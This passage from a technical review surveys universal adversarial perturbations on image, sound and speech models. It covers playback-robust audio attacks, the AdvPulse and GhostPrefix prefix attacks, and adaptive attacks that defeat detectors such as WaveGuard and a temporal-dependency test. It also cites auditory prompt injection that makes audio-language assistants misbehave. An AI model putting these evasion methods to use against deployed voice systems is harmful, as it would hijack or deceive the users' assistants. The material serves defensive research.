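The noise samples are also very similar to one another. Each second of noise contains so many independent values that its loudness is almost always the same and its energy is spread nearly evenly over the frequencies. A million samples therefore cover much less of the space than one might expect.

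The relevant volume is the part near real clips, and even that may be the wrong thing to measure. A class can fill very little of the space and still lie just across the boundary from most clips in some direction. Researchers could use DeepFool's distance estimates to test whether "left" and "unknown" are usually the closest classes.

### The feature explanation

Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). They argue that a universal perturbation contains features of a class, and that the network responds more strongly to these than to the features of the image.

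Their method compares logits, the scores a network calculates for each class before converting them to probabilities. They fed the network an image a, a perturbation b, and the sum c = a + b, which gave three lists of 1,000 logits. They calculated the correlation of the sum's logits with each of the other two lists. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. The input with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's response.

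To check this measure, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and the correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time. In the other 555, the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer to each other.

The researchers then added a universal perturbation for VGG-19, targeted at "sea lion", to a photograph. The logits of the sum correlated with those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. With ordinary random noise, the logits correlate with those of the photograph instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the image as behaving like noise to the perturbation.

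With perturbations made for a single image, by contrast, the logits still depended mainly on the photograph, even though the label changed. Such a perturbation seems to produce features of the wrong class only when added to the image it was made for.

The "sea lion" result is not surprising, since the attack targeted that class. An untargeted universal perturbation is a better test of why dominant classes appear even when the attack doesn't target one. This perturbation also contributed more than the photograph did, but by a smaller margin than the targeted one.

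Ye and colleagues fed each of the nine untargeted perturbations to its network without a photograph, and every time the network assigned it to the dominant class. On VGG-16, "brain coral" was also the easiest class to target. A perturbation aimed at it succeeded on 94% of images, compared with 73% to 84% for ten randomly chosen classes.

If images behave like noise, an attacker shouldn't need the images that the network was trained on. Zhang and colleagues made targeted perturbations for eight classes using four photograph collections. On VGG-16, the average success rate was 75.0% with ImageNet and between 73.4% and 75.1% with the other three. But random noise and plain white images worked less well than photographs, so the comparison to noise is only approximate.

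### Why one pattern can move many images

Jetley and colleagues found a property of image networks that helps explain how one pattern can affect so many images. Along the directions they studied, a class score is approximately the sum of two separate parts:

F(x) ≈ G(s) + H(the rest of x)

Here s is the component of the image along the direction. Moving the image further along the direction changes G but not H, so the class's score rises by a similar amount on images that start with a similar s. Suppose "frog" is 3 points behind the leading class on one image, 5 points behind on another and 9 on a third. A perturbation that adds 6 points to "frog" and nothing to the other classes makes the model classify the first two images as frogs.

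The same arithmetic may explain why most inputs usually end up in one class, although this is an inference rather than a published result. A perturbation has a limited length. If an attacker divides it equally between two directions at right angles, each component has 1/√2, or about 71%, of the full length. If scores rise in proportion to length, "frog" and one other class then gain about 4.2 points each. That is no longer enough to turn the second image into a frog, so the attack fails on that image unless the other class was less than 4.2 points behind. Concentrating on one class is therefore often more effective than splitting the perturbation.

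This account is compatible with the geometric explanation that different inputs are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) treats geometry and features as two perspectives on universal perturbations, and says research into why these perturbations exist is still at an early stage.

The features in a universal perturbation may have little to do with those that normally identify the class. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) perturbed images towards randomly chosen classes, relabelled them with those classes, and trained a new network on them. Because the original content no longer matched the labels, the network could learn the classes only from the perturbations.

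The new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations had been made for single images, but only 23.2% when they were universal. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Yet the universal perturbations looked more like their target classes, with visible patterns such as birds and the heads of dogs and cats. A universal perturbation can therefore contain a pattern that strongly triggers a class, but little of the information that distinguishes that class in real photographs.

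### Perturbations made from confidence alone

Vadillo and colleagues found similar evidence for features in sound. When they gave the command classifier a universal perturbation without any speech, it assigned the perturbation to the dominant class with high confidence.

They also tracked three quantities while the algorithm built each perturbation: the fooling rate, the share of clips misclassified as the dominant class, and the network's confidence that the perturbation itself belonged to that class. During the first pass through the clips, this confidence had an average correlation of 0.79 with the fooling rate and 0.91 with the share misclassified as the dominant class.

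These correlations don't show that the confidence causes the misclassifications. The perturbation grows from zero, so quantities that increase with its size will tend to rise together.

The next experiment is much better evidence because it changed the network's confidence deliberately. Vadillo and colleagues started with faint random noise and adjusted it only to make the network more confident that the noise alone belonged to a chosen class. They made 100 perturbations for each of the twelve classes, with the same size limit of 0.1. They used no speech clips to make these perturbations and did not try to make the network misclassify speech.

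The results still worked as universal perturbations. Those made for "left" had an average fooling rate of 32.6%, not far below the 37.9% of the perturbations built from 1,200 clips. For every target class, at least 83% of the fooled clips were assigned to that class.

| Class | Accuracy on clean clips | Mean fooling rate when targeted by confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| "left" | 89.8% | 32.6% |
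| "unknown" | 66.4% | 30.3% |
| "up" | 92.0% | 25.5% |
| "no" | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| "silence" | 99.5% | 17.9% |
| "yes" | 94.0% | 16.9% |

"Left", "unknown" and "up" had the three highest fooling rates of the twelve classes, in the same order in which they became dominant as Vadillo and colleagues barred one class after another. This match supports their conclusion that a class becomes dominant when the network is especially sensitive to its patterns. The match is not perfect, since "stop" never became dominant even though its fooling rate, 25.1%, was almost as high as that of "up".

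The experiment doesn't explain why the network is more sensitive to "left" than to "yes". Some of the difference could also come from the optimisation, which always stopped after 100 steps. Vadillo and colleagues don't report what confidence the perturbations for each class had reached by then.

Disturbed clips may also end up in "unknown" simply because they no longer resemble any command, since that class has no single word and is the one the network classifies least accurately. But the confidence experiment shows that specific patterns can also trigger "unknown". Low accuracy can't explain dominance in general, because the network classifies "left" more accurately than average, while "no" has the second-lowest accuracy and was never dominant.

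The low fooling rate on "silence" clips is harder to reconcile with the feature explanation. The network classifies a perturbation alone as "left" with high confidence, so adding the perturbation to a clip with no speech should easily change the clip's classification. But these clips contain background noise, which may be loud enough to compete with the perturbation.

### The same effect in both domains

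Dominant classes occur in audio as well as in images, and the feature explanation seems to apply to audio too, though the evidence comes from one small model. In both domains, the network classifies an untargeted universal perturbation on its own as the dominant class, and that class is also the easiest to target.

The evidence from images is broader because it comes from networks of several designs with 1,000 classes, while the audio evidence comes from a single network with twelve classes, one of which is a catch-all. Vadillo and colleagues also tested only part of the feature explanation. They showed that the class the network assigns to a perturbation alone predicts the class it assigns to fooled clips, but they did not compare the logits of the clip, the perturbation and their sum. It therefore remains untested on this classifier whether speech behaves like noise relative to a universal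 perturbation, as photographs seem to.

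## What time adds: alignment, context and sequences of outputs

The universal perturbations for the command classifier lasted exactly one second, like the clips, and Vadillo and colleagues added each one from the clip's first sample. The classifier then had to give only one answer. An attack on live speech is harder. Researchers often attribute the difficulty to the "temporal structure" of sound, but that phrase can mean at least four things:

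- Position: the attacker doesn't know when the speech will start, or where the recogniser will cut the sound into frames.
- Length: recordings vary in length, while a universal perturbation is fixed.
- Context: the network's output at one moment depends on the sound at other moments.
- Sequence output: a transcript has many parts, and a targeted attack has to get all of them right.

Sequence output comes from the task rather than from sound itself. A network that writes captions for photographs also produces a sequence.

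### The frame grid

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, starts a new frame every 320 samples. Adding 160 samples of silence to the start of a recording moves every frame boundary to a different point in the speech, so the network receives different numbers even though the speech is unchanged.

Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested whether an attack still works when the recording is shifted relative to the frame boundaries. They made four adversarial recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method and added between 0 and 800 samples of silence, at most a twentieth of a second. With no silence, DeepSpeech transcribed the target phrases exactly. At other offsets, the transcripts differed from the targets by up to 30 characters, most of a short sentence. The pattern repeated every 320 samples, because offsets of 320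 and 640 divide the speech into frames in the same way as no offset, so the attack depends on where the frame boundaries fall. Recordings that Qin and colleagues had made for Lingvo showed the same pattern with a period of 512 samples, the frame step in that system.

The shift also changed the MFCCs of an adversarial recording more than those of the original speech. The optimiser had evidently fitted the perturbation to one set of frame boundaries.

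Dörr and colleagues fixed this by varying the offset while they made the perturbation. At each step of the optimisation, they put a random amount of silence before the recording and enough after it to make 320 samples in total. In 1,000 steps, the expected number of different offsets is

320 × (1 − (319/320)^1000) ≈ 306,

so the perturbation meets nearly all of the 320 possible alignments. Three of the four new recordings produced the exact target at every offset tested, and the fourth was never wrong by more than one character. Sensitivity to the frame grid was therefore a flaw in how researchers made the earlier examples, and an attacker can remove it.

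Outside the laboratory, an attacker can't avoid unknown offsets. Sound travels about 2.1 centimetres in the time between two samples, so moving the loudspeaker 3.4 metres shifts the recording by half a DeepSpeech frame. The attacker also doesn't know when the recogniser started its first frame.

Training on random offsets helped only partly when Dörr and colleagues played the recordings through a loudspeaker 10 centimetres from a microphone. The average number of character errors fell from 28.0 to 17.6 for a 29-character target, but only from 19.2 to 18.9 for a 22-character one. DeepSpeech also made many errors on ordinary speech in this set-up, averaging 15.7 on a 28-character phrase, so the test can't show how much of the failure was due to the attack and how much to the recogniser.

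Dörr and colleagues compare a time offset in audio to rotating an image, which can also change a classifier's answer. In both media, an attacker controls the alignment when editing a file but not when relying on a camera or microphone. Misalignment is a more common problem in audio because voice assistants listen continuously, while most image attacks in the literature alter a file.

### A short sound at an unknown moment

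Dörr and colleagues shifted the speech and the perturbation together. If someone is speaking live and the attacker plays the perturbation from a separate loudspeaker, the two can also shift relative to each other, which can weaken the attack much more. In the HuBERT experiment described earlier, shifting only the perturbation removed nearly all of its effect.

In 2020, Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse*, made perturbations that work at unknown moments. Each lasts half a second. The method averages over recordings x and delays τ, and looks for the perturbation v that minimises

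average of [ L( f(x + shift(v, τ)), target ) + α × ‖v‖₂ ].

L is a loss that falls as the model's probability for the target class rises, and α sets the penalty on the size of v. In each round of the optimisation, the algorithm picks a random delay, adds the pulse at that delay, and adjusts the pulse to make the target more likely. The resulting pulse has to work on average over all delays, so it can't depend on coinciding with a particular speech sound.

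The adversarial pulses were tested on two models that each give a single label. One identifies which of ten people is speaking, and the other recognises ten command words. Adding the pulses to new recordings at every possible delay, in one-millisecond steps, produced about two million test cases. The speaker model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.9% of cases, and the command model did so in 96.8%.

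This works because both models combine information from the whole clip before producing an output, so strong evidence for the target can affect the result wherever it occurs. In a preliminary test, a 0.16-second pulse changed the identified speaker whether it fell during speech or in a pause.

Li and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each pair of true and target classes, for example to turn "stop" into "on". Each had to work on many recordings of one word or one speaker, but not on every word or speaker. The success rates therefore apply only if the attacker knows in advance which command is coming or who is about to speak.

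The pulses were also audible. Li and colleagues shaped them to resemble birdsong, so that people might mistake them for a phone notification. In a test with one person speaking live at 60 to 62 decibels, a pulse at 50 decibels succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts. At 45 decibels, close to the room's background noise, it succeeded in 32. A pulse 10 decibels below the speech is far above the −32 dB convention, so the attack relies on people taking the pulse for an ordinary sound.

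The closest equivalent in images is an adversarial patch, a small pattern that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene. An attacker can prepare a patch for unknown positions in the same way, by training it at many random ones, and Li and colleagues adapted their averaging method from work on images. But a patch covers whatever is behind it, so its pixels look much the same on any background. The pulse mixes with the speech, so the features in those frames depend on both, and it has to be loud or flexible enough to work with whatever the person is saying.

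### Recordings of different lengths

Any photograph can be resized to fit the network, but resizing a recording would change its speed, so an attacker has to fit the perturbation to the speech another way.

One option is to repeat a pattern and cut off the excess, as in an earlier universal attack on speaker recognition that Li and colleagues describe. But repetition can bring back the problem of frame alignment. A pattern of 8,800 samples lasts 27.5 DeepSpeech frame steps, so every second copy would start half a step out of alignment. The attacker could choose a pattern that lasts a whole number of steps, or train the pattern on random offsets.

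AdvPulse instead uses a half-second pulse. In its tests, the pulse filled half of each command clip and 29% of each 1.75-second speaker clip, but it would fill only 5% of a ten-second recording. If a classifier averages features over the whole recording, the pulse's influence should shrink in about the same proportion. The high success rates on short clips may therefore not hold for longer ones.

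An attacker can also play the adversarial sound before the speech starts. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) uses a prefix of about one second that never overlaps the words. The prefix doesn't have to match the length of the speech or line up with any part of it. It can affect how the recogniser interprets the words only because the recogniser uses earlier sound or text as context.

### Playback in a room

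When a loudspeaker plays a sound in a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound and then many echoes from the walls and furniture. The room's impulse response, h, records the strength and delay of each one. It is roughly what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. The recording y of any other sound s is then

y[n] = h[0] × s[n] + h[1] × s[n−1] + h[2] × s[n−2] + …

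Each sample of the recording is a weighted sum of the current and all earlier samples of the source audio. This operation, called convolution, spreads a perturbation meant for one moment into later moments.

A half-strength echo that arrives 800 samples after the direct sound is delayed by 50 milliseconds and has travelled an extra 17 metres. It repeats everything the attacker put into one DeepSpeech frame 2.5 frame steps later, where it may interfere with a different speech sound. Much shorter echoes change the balance of frequencies. With a half-strength echo after 5 milliseconds, a steady 200 hertz tone rises to 1.5 times its original amplitude because the echo arrives in phase, while a 300 hertz tone falls to half because the echo arrives in the opposite phase.

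*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* averages the attack's loss over 615 impulse responses from existing databases to prepare the attack for unknown rooms. It also limits the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well, and adds random noise during the optimisation.

The attack hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second pieces of music. DeepSpeech transcribed the hidden phrase correctly in all ten plays of each of the six combinations, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. The SNR ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB, so the perturbations were loud compared with those in attacks on files.

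To see what each part of the method contributed, the researchers repeated the attack on "hello world" with some parts left out. Without the impulse responses, it still worked but needed far more noise:

| Music | SNR with impulse responses | SNR without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bach, cello | 9.3 dB | −4.2 dB |
| Owl City, song with vocals | 11.8 dB | −3.8 dB |

The differences of 13.5 and 15.6 dB mean the perturbation needed about 22 and 36 times as much energy. Leaving out the frequency limit or the random noise made the attack fail altogether. These results come from one phrase, one room and a short distance, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

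Simulating rooms also seems to make a perturbation less dependent on its alignment with the frame grid. Dörr and colleagues found that Qin and colleagues' recordings made mainly to survive playback were less sensitive to added silence than those also made hard to hear. This makes sense because an echo is a delayed copy of the sound, so training a perturbation on many echoes also trains it on many offsets.

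Attackers who print adversarial images simulate changes in size, angle and brightness, just as attackers who play adversarial audio in a room simulate echoes. A camera can blur a pixel into its neighbours, but echoes can spread a sound over several tenths of a second, long enough to overlap the next word.

### Context as a test for attacks

Speech recognisers use the surrounding sound to interpret each moment. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, turned this into a test for adversarial recordings:

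1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Cut the recording after a share k of its length, such as half, and transcribe only the first part.
3. Compare this transcript with the opening of the full one. If they differ too much, treat the recording as an attack.

Ordinary speech usually passes this test because the transcript of its first half closely matches the start of the full transcript. In one example, the full recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". An attacked recording gave "this is an adversarial example" in full but "thes on adequate" for the first half. The attacker had optimised the perturbation for the full recording, so the first half alone no longer produced the start of the target phrase.

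Yang and colleagues ran the test on Carlini and Wagner's attack, using recordings of about four seconds from the LibriSpeech and Common Voice collections. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Cutting the recordings in half and counting word errors gave 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. A small neural network that they trained to detect attacks scored only 0.645 and 0.712.

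An attacker who knows about the test can try to pass it. Yang and colleagues tried three such adaptive attacks:

- Changing only the first part of the recording succeeded in 2% of cases.
- Attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed, because the joined recording no longer produced the target phrase.
- Optimising the full recording and its first part together was much more effective. The full recording had to produce the whole phrase, and the first part had to produce its opening.

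| Cut points the attacker prepared for | Cut point in the test | AUC (word errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 |
| 1/2 | random | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | random | 0.785 |

When the attacker knew the cut point, the test was only slightly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues concluded that choosing the cut point at random keeps the test robust. But the AUC for random cut points fell from 0.889 to 0.785 when the attacker prepared for three cut points instead of one, so preparing for more might lower it further.

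Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) report in *WaveGuard* that a later study defeated the defence by including several cut points in the attack, which fooled the detector every time with very little extra noise. An attacker can apparently make a perturbation consistent over time by optimising for consistency, much as Dörr and colleagues removed the dependence on the frame grid.

### WaveGuard and the every-time-step argument

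A common defence for images is to compress, smooth or otherwise transform the input before classifying it, in the hope of destroying the perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable. Such defences often stop attackers who don't know about them, but adaptive attackers usually succeed by including the transformation in their optimisation.

Hussain and colleagues argue that this works less well on speech. To fool an image classifier, an attacker needs the original and transformed images to get the same wrong label, but to fool a speech recogniser, both versions of the audio have to produce the right piece of the target phrase at every time step. If each word of a 20-word target independently had a 95% chance of surviving the transformation, the whole phrase would survive only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Needing every part to be right may also make targeted attacks less likely to transfer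 between recognisers.

The WaveGuard detector transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags it as adversarial if the two transcripts differ too much. The WaveGuard paper tests five transformations. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples to fewer levels, and filtering out some high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One estimates a new waveform from the recording's mel spectrogram. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), describes each short stretch of sound by the shape of the vocal tract that could have produced it.

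All five transformations worked well against attackers who didn't know about the defence, with detection accuracy of 95% to 100% on targeted attacks. Hussain and colleagues then attacked DeepSpeech with full knowledge of each transformation. They searched for a perturbation that made DeepSpeech output the target phrase both with and without the transformation, and raised the limit on the perturbation's size until the defence failed. The table gives this limit as the largest change allowed to any audio sample, on a scale that runs to 32,768.

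| Transformation | Limit | Perturbation relative to speech | Exact target after transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 500 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Rounding | 500 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Mel | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
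| Mel | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the transcripts of attacked recordings changed less than those of clean ones. Without any defence, the attack needed a perturbation of only −45.3 dB. The mel and LPC transformations forced the attacker to make it about 30 dB louder, which people would clearly hear.

The table is good evidence that these two transformations work as defences, but weak evidence for the argument about time steps. Every row used the same recogniser and task, and required the attacker to get every character right. If that requirement protected speech, the simple transformations should have worked too, yet the attacker needed only about 1 dB more distortion to get past filtering. The mel and LPC defences probably worked because they rebuild the waveform, which discards much of the detail that the perturbation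 relies on and makes the optimisation harder.

Yang and colleagues had also found that simple transformations fail against adaptive attacks, which succeeded on DeepSpeech 90% to 100% of the time despite resampling, rounding or smoothing. But beating the rounding defence took a perturbation of about −10 dB, far louder than the −36.7 dB in WaveGuard's test, even though WaveGuard rounded more coarsely. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues changed samples only by whole rounding steps, while the later attack could move a sample just past the point where it rounds differently. The noise needed therefore depends on the attack as well as the defence, and a better attack on the mel transformation might need less than the −15 dB that one attack needed.

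Researchers could test the argument directly by applying the same transformations to the inputs of a command classifier and a speech recogniser and comparing how much extra noise an adaptive attacker needs for each. Existing results for classifiers vary too much to replace such a test. Yang and colleagues tested a very quiet attack on a command classifier, and rounding cut its success rate from 84% to 2.1%. Li and colleagues used louder pulses, which still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time after rounding, resampling, filtering or MP3 compression. Neither attack was adapted to the transformations, so the difference probably reflects the strength of the perturbations.

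### Untargeted attacks and newer recognisers

The argument about time steps doesn't apply to untargeted attacks, and a long output can make them easier. If each of 20 words has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance of at least one error. Researchers usually require more than one error to count an attack as successful, but the attacker still doesn't need to produce a particular word at a particular moment.

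An untargeted attacker can evade WaveGuard with any wrong transcript that stays similar after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues found untargeted universal perturbations harder to detect than targeted attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Detection accuracy was between 83% and 92%, depending on the transformation. They explain that these perturbations distort the original words instead of replacing them with a very different phrase, so the transcript changes less when the transformation restores the original words. Their adaptive attacks were all targeted, so they didn't test the mel and LPC defences against an adaptive untargeted attack.

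For targeted attacks, the argument depends on every output being a separate obstacle, which is doubtful for autoregressive recognisers such as Whisper. Once an attack has produced "open the", the decoder is more likely to write "door", so getting the first words right can make the later ones easier. Some targets involve hardly any sequence. An attacker who wants an empty transcript only has to make Whisper end it immediately.

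There is also direct evidence that long outputs don't rule out targeted universal attacks. Cao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Towards targeted audio-agnostic adversarial attacks to end-to-end ASR models*, found single perturbations that make a recogniser output a chosen transcript for previously unseen speech. Carlini and Wagner had left this strict kind of universal perturbation as an open question. Cao, Han and colleagues studied a CTC model and two kinds of model that use earlier text to predict what comes next.

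The GhostPrefix results suggest that newer designs are vulnerable too. Liu and colleagues tested 13 open recognisers, including CTC and encoder–decoder models, using a sound prefix made to resemble background noise. When they fed the sound directly to the recognisers, the prefix replaced the transcript with a chosen one in 93.4% of attempts on average, and put a chosen phrase in front of the real words in 97.6%. When they played it through a loudspeaker, the averages were 89.5% and 91.5%. The results come from a new preprint, and because the prefix is a separate, audible sound, they don't show that a faint perturbation would work as well.

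A prefix that adds a phrase would probably also pass the test of Yang and colleagues, judging by how the test works. The test cuts off the end of the recording, so the prefix at the start remains. The transcripts of the full and shortened recordings should then both begin with the attacker's phrase and continue with the same real words, so they would match, as transcripts of ordinary speech should.

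## How well universal attacks work on images, sounds and speech

Universal attacks work on image classifiers, sound classifiers and speech recognisers. Published success rates range from below 50% to above 99%, but they don't show which type of system is most vulnerable, because the studies define success differently.

### What counts as a success

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) counts an attack as successful only if the character error rate (CER) exceeds 0.5. The CER is the number of character edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one, divided by the length of the original. This test is stricter than the definition used for images, which only requires the output to change. Suppose someone says "open the garage door" and a recogniser writes "open a garage door". The attack meets the image definition,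 but a reader would still understand the transcript. Changing "the" to "a" takes three edits and the original has 20 characters, including spaces, so the CER is only 0.15.

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful only if the transcript is empty. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack assistants that take both sound and text. They count an attack as successful only if the response shows a misbehaviour the attacker chose in advance.

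| Study | Systems attacked | What counts as a success | Rate on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | six image classifiers | the label changes | 78–94% |
| Vadillo and Santana | a spoken-command classifier | a correct label changes | 47% |
| Abdoli and colleagues | six sound classifiers | the label changes | 83–92% |
| Neekhara and colleagues | DeepSpeech | CER above 0.5 | 56–89% |
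| Raina and colleagues | eight Whisper models | the transcript is empty | 98–99.7% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 13 audio-language models | the response shows a chosen misbehaviour | 79–96% |

An empty transcript has a CER of 1, so every success by the Whisper standard would also count by the DeepSpeech standard, and every success by the DeepSpeech standard is a changed output. The reverse isn't true, so a 98% rate of empty transcripts is a stronger result than a 98% rate of changed outputs. But it's impossible to tell whether 60% by a strict standard is better or worse than 80% by a loose one.

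The rates also have different baselines. Random noise of the same norm as the universal perturbation changed 10% of CaffeNet's labels, while a random sound played before the speech never produced an empty Whisper transcript. A targeted attack on a classifier with ten equally common classes starts at about 10%, because a tenth of the clips already belong to the target class.

### Images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to make one perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, then tested it on 50,000 other images. No pixel value could change by more than 10. The perturbations changed 93% to 94% of the labels on CaffeNet and VGG-F, two older and shallower networks, and 78% to 84% on the other four.

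When they repeated the test with an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, the order of the networks changed. VGG-16 had been the second least vulnerable of the six under the pixel limit, but it became the most vulnerable, at 90%. The two limits allow different amounts of change, since a perturbation that shifts every colour value by 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. A comparison of vulnerability therefore depends on how the researchers limit the perturbation, even with the same images, networks and standard of success.

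They also tried each perturbation from the first test on the other five networks. The rows show the network on which they made it, and the columns show the network they tested:

| Made on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93% | 74% | 40% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| VGG-F | 72% | 94% | 42% | 42% | 48% | 47% |
| VGG-16 | 56% | 63% | 78% | 73% | 57% | 63% |
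| VGG-19 | 57% | 64% | 74% | 78% | 54% | 58% |
| GoogLeNet | 44% | 46% | 39% | 40% | 79% | 46% |
| ResNet-152 | 46% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 51% | 84% |

The average over the 30 transfers is 52%. The four highest rates are between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and VGG-F and CaffeNet both have eight layers and a similar design. Without those four rates, the average is 49%, so a perturbation made on one network still changes about half the labels on an unrelated one.

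Universal perturbations don't transfer equally well in both directions between two networks. Those computed on VGG-19 fooled GoogLeNet on 54% of images, but those computed on GoogLeNet fooled VGG-19 on only 40%. An attacker who doesn't know the target network would therefore do better to compute the perturbation on one of the two deeper VGG networks.

### Spoken commands

In their 2019 study, Vadillo and Santana varied how universal a perturbation had to be, requiring it to work on every clip of one command, of two commands, or of all twelve classes of the classifier described earlier. They kept the ℓ2 limit at 0.1, made five perturbations for each case, and reported the one that did best on the training clips. They then tried each of these on a second network with the same design but different weights and a different way of computing the MFCCs.

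| Perturbation made for | Fooling rate, original network | Fooling rate, second network | Average level relative to the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class (average of 12) | 66% | 23% | −42 dB |
| Two classes (average of 6 pairs) | 53% | 29% | −42 dB |
| All twelve classes | 47% | 39% | −36 dB |

As a perturbation covers more classes, it works less well on the network it was made for and better on a second network. Vadillo and Santana suggest that a perturbation that generalises across many classes also generalises better across models. That is plausible, but the fully universal perturbation was also 5 to 6 dB louder by the peak measure, and louder noise alone might cause more errors on the second network. Testing random noise at the same level would help separate the two explanations.

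Fooling rates varied widely between classes around the 47% average. The fully universal perturbation fooled the original network on 69% of "off" clips and 66% of "yes" clips, but on none of the "left" clips, probably because "left" was the dominant class, as it was for most perturbations in the later study. The perturbation for the pair "yes" and "left" showed the same pattern, fooling the network on 71% of "yes" clips and no "left" clips.

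The later study's average of 38% is lower partly because it covers ten perturbations, while the 47% is for the best of five.

### Environmental sounds

Abdoli and colleagues compared the algorithm used on images with their own method on UrbanSound8k, a collection of 8,732 short recordings in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and street music.

The algorithm from images is greedy: it takes one clip at a time and moves on as soon as the network gets that clip wrong. The penalty method adjusts the perturbation on batches of 100 clips and continues past the decision boundary until the network is wrong by a set margin.

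Both methods fooled the networks on at least 90% of the 1,000 training clips, which was the point at which they were set to stop. On 874 new clips, the greedy perturbations did worse. The table gives the untargeted results, with the SNR in brackets:

| Network | Greedy method | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41% (25.2 dB) | 88% (20.4 dB) |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 74% (22.9 dB) | 86% (20.6 dB) |
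| ENVnet-V2 | 67% (25.0 dB) | 83% (18.7 dB) |
| SincNet | 89% (24.0 dB) | 92% (30.0 dB) |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 84% (26.4 dB) | 87% (23.6 dB) |

In the untargeted attacks, the penalty method outperformed the greedy method on all five networks, but it also used more noise on four of them. On 1D CNN Rand, where its lead was largest, its perturbation had about three times as much energy. The targeted attacks are a fairer comparison because the two methods' SNRs were within 2 dB of each other. In those attacks, the penalty method had success rates of 85% to 97%, compared with 67% to 90% for the greedy method. The penalty method is therefore better, but by less than the untargeted results suggest.

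The advantage nearly disappeared with more training data. Abdoli and colleagues also attacked the winning entry in a public competition on spoken commands, using 3,000 clips. The greedy method succeeded on 83% of new clips and the penalty method on 88%, and both reached about 85% in targeted attacks. Either perturbation cut the model's accuracy to 19%. Abdoli and colleagues call this near random guessing, although random guesses among the model's 32 outputs would be right only about 3% of the time.

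The penalty method's main strength is that it needs very little data. Perturbations made from a single recording caused 1D CNN Gamma to misclassify 70% of new clips on average, and to assign 60% to a chosen class.

All of these perturbations were fairly loud. The greedy method could change a sample by up to 20% of the full range in untargeted attacks and 12% in targeted ones. People in listening tests could hear the noise but still recognised the original sounds. The attacks worked poorly when played through a loudspeaker.

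Loudness also seems to explain much of the transfer between networks. The next table lists the untargeted penalty perturbations from loudest to quietest:

| Made on | SNR | Success on that network | Average success on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENVnet-V2 | 18.7 dB | 83% | 47% |
| 1D CNN Rand | 20.4 dB | 88% | 49% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 20.6 dB | 86% | 52% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 23.6 dB | 87% | 24% |
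| SincNet | 30.0 dB | 92% | 15% |

SincNet was the easiest network to fool, so the optimiser found a quiet perturbation for it, and that perturbation had little effect on the other networks. The three loudest perturbations fooled the other networks about half the time. Some of that effect could be ordinary sensitivity to noise, which the study doesn't measure separately.

Targeted perturbations from the penalty method put only 13% of clips into the chosen class on other networks, barely more than the 10% expected without any attack. Those from the greedy method averaged 27%, even though the greedy method worked less well on the original network.

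### Speech recognition

DeepFool, the algorithm that finds the nearest decision boundary to an image, can't be used directly on a speech recogniser such as DeepSpeech, which makes a separate choice for every frame and so has many boundaries. Neekhara and colleagues kept the loop over training examples but replaced the DeepFool step. When the current perturbation fails on a recording, they adjust it to make the original transcript less likely, until the character error rate (CER) passes 0.5.

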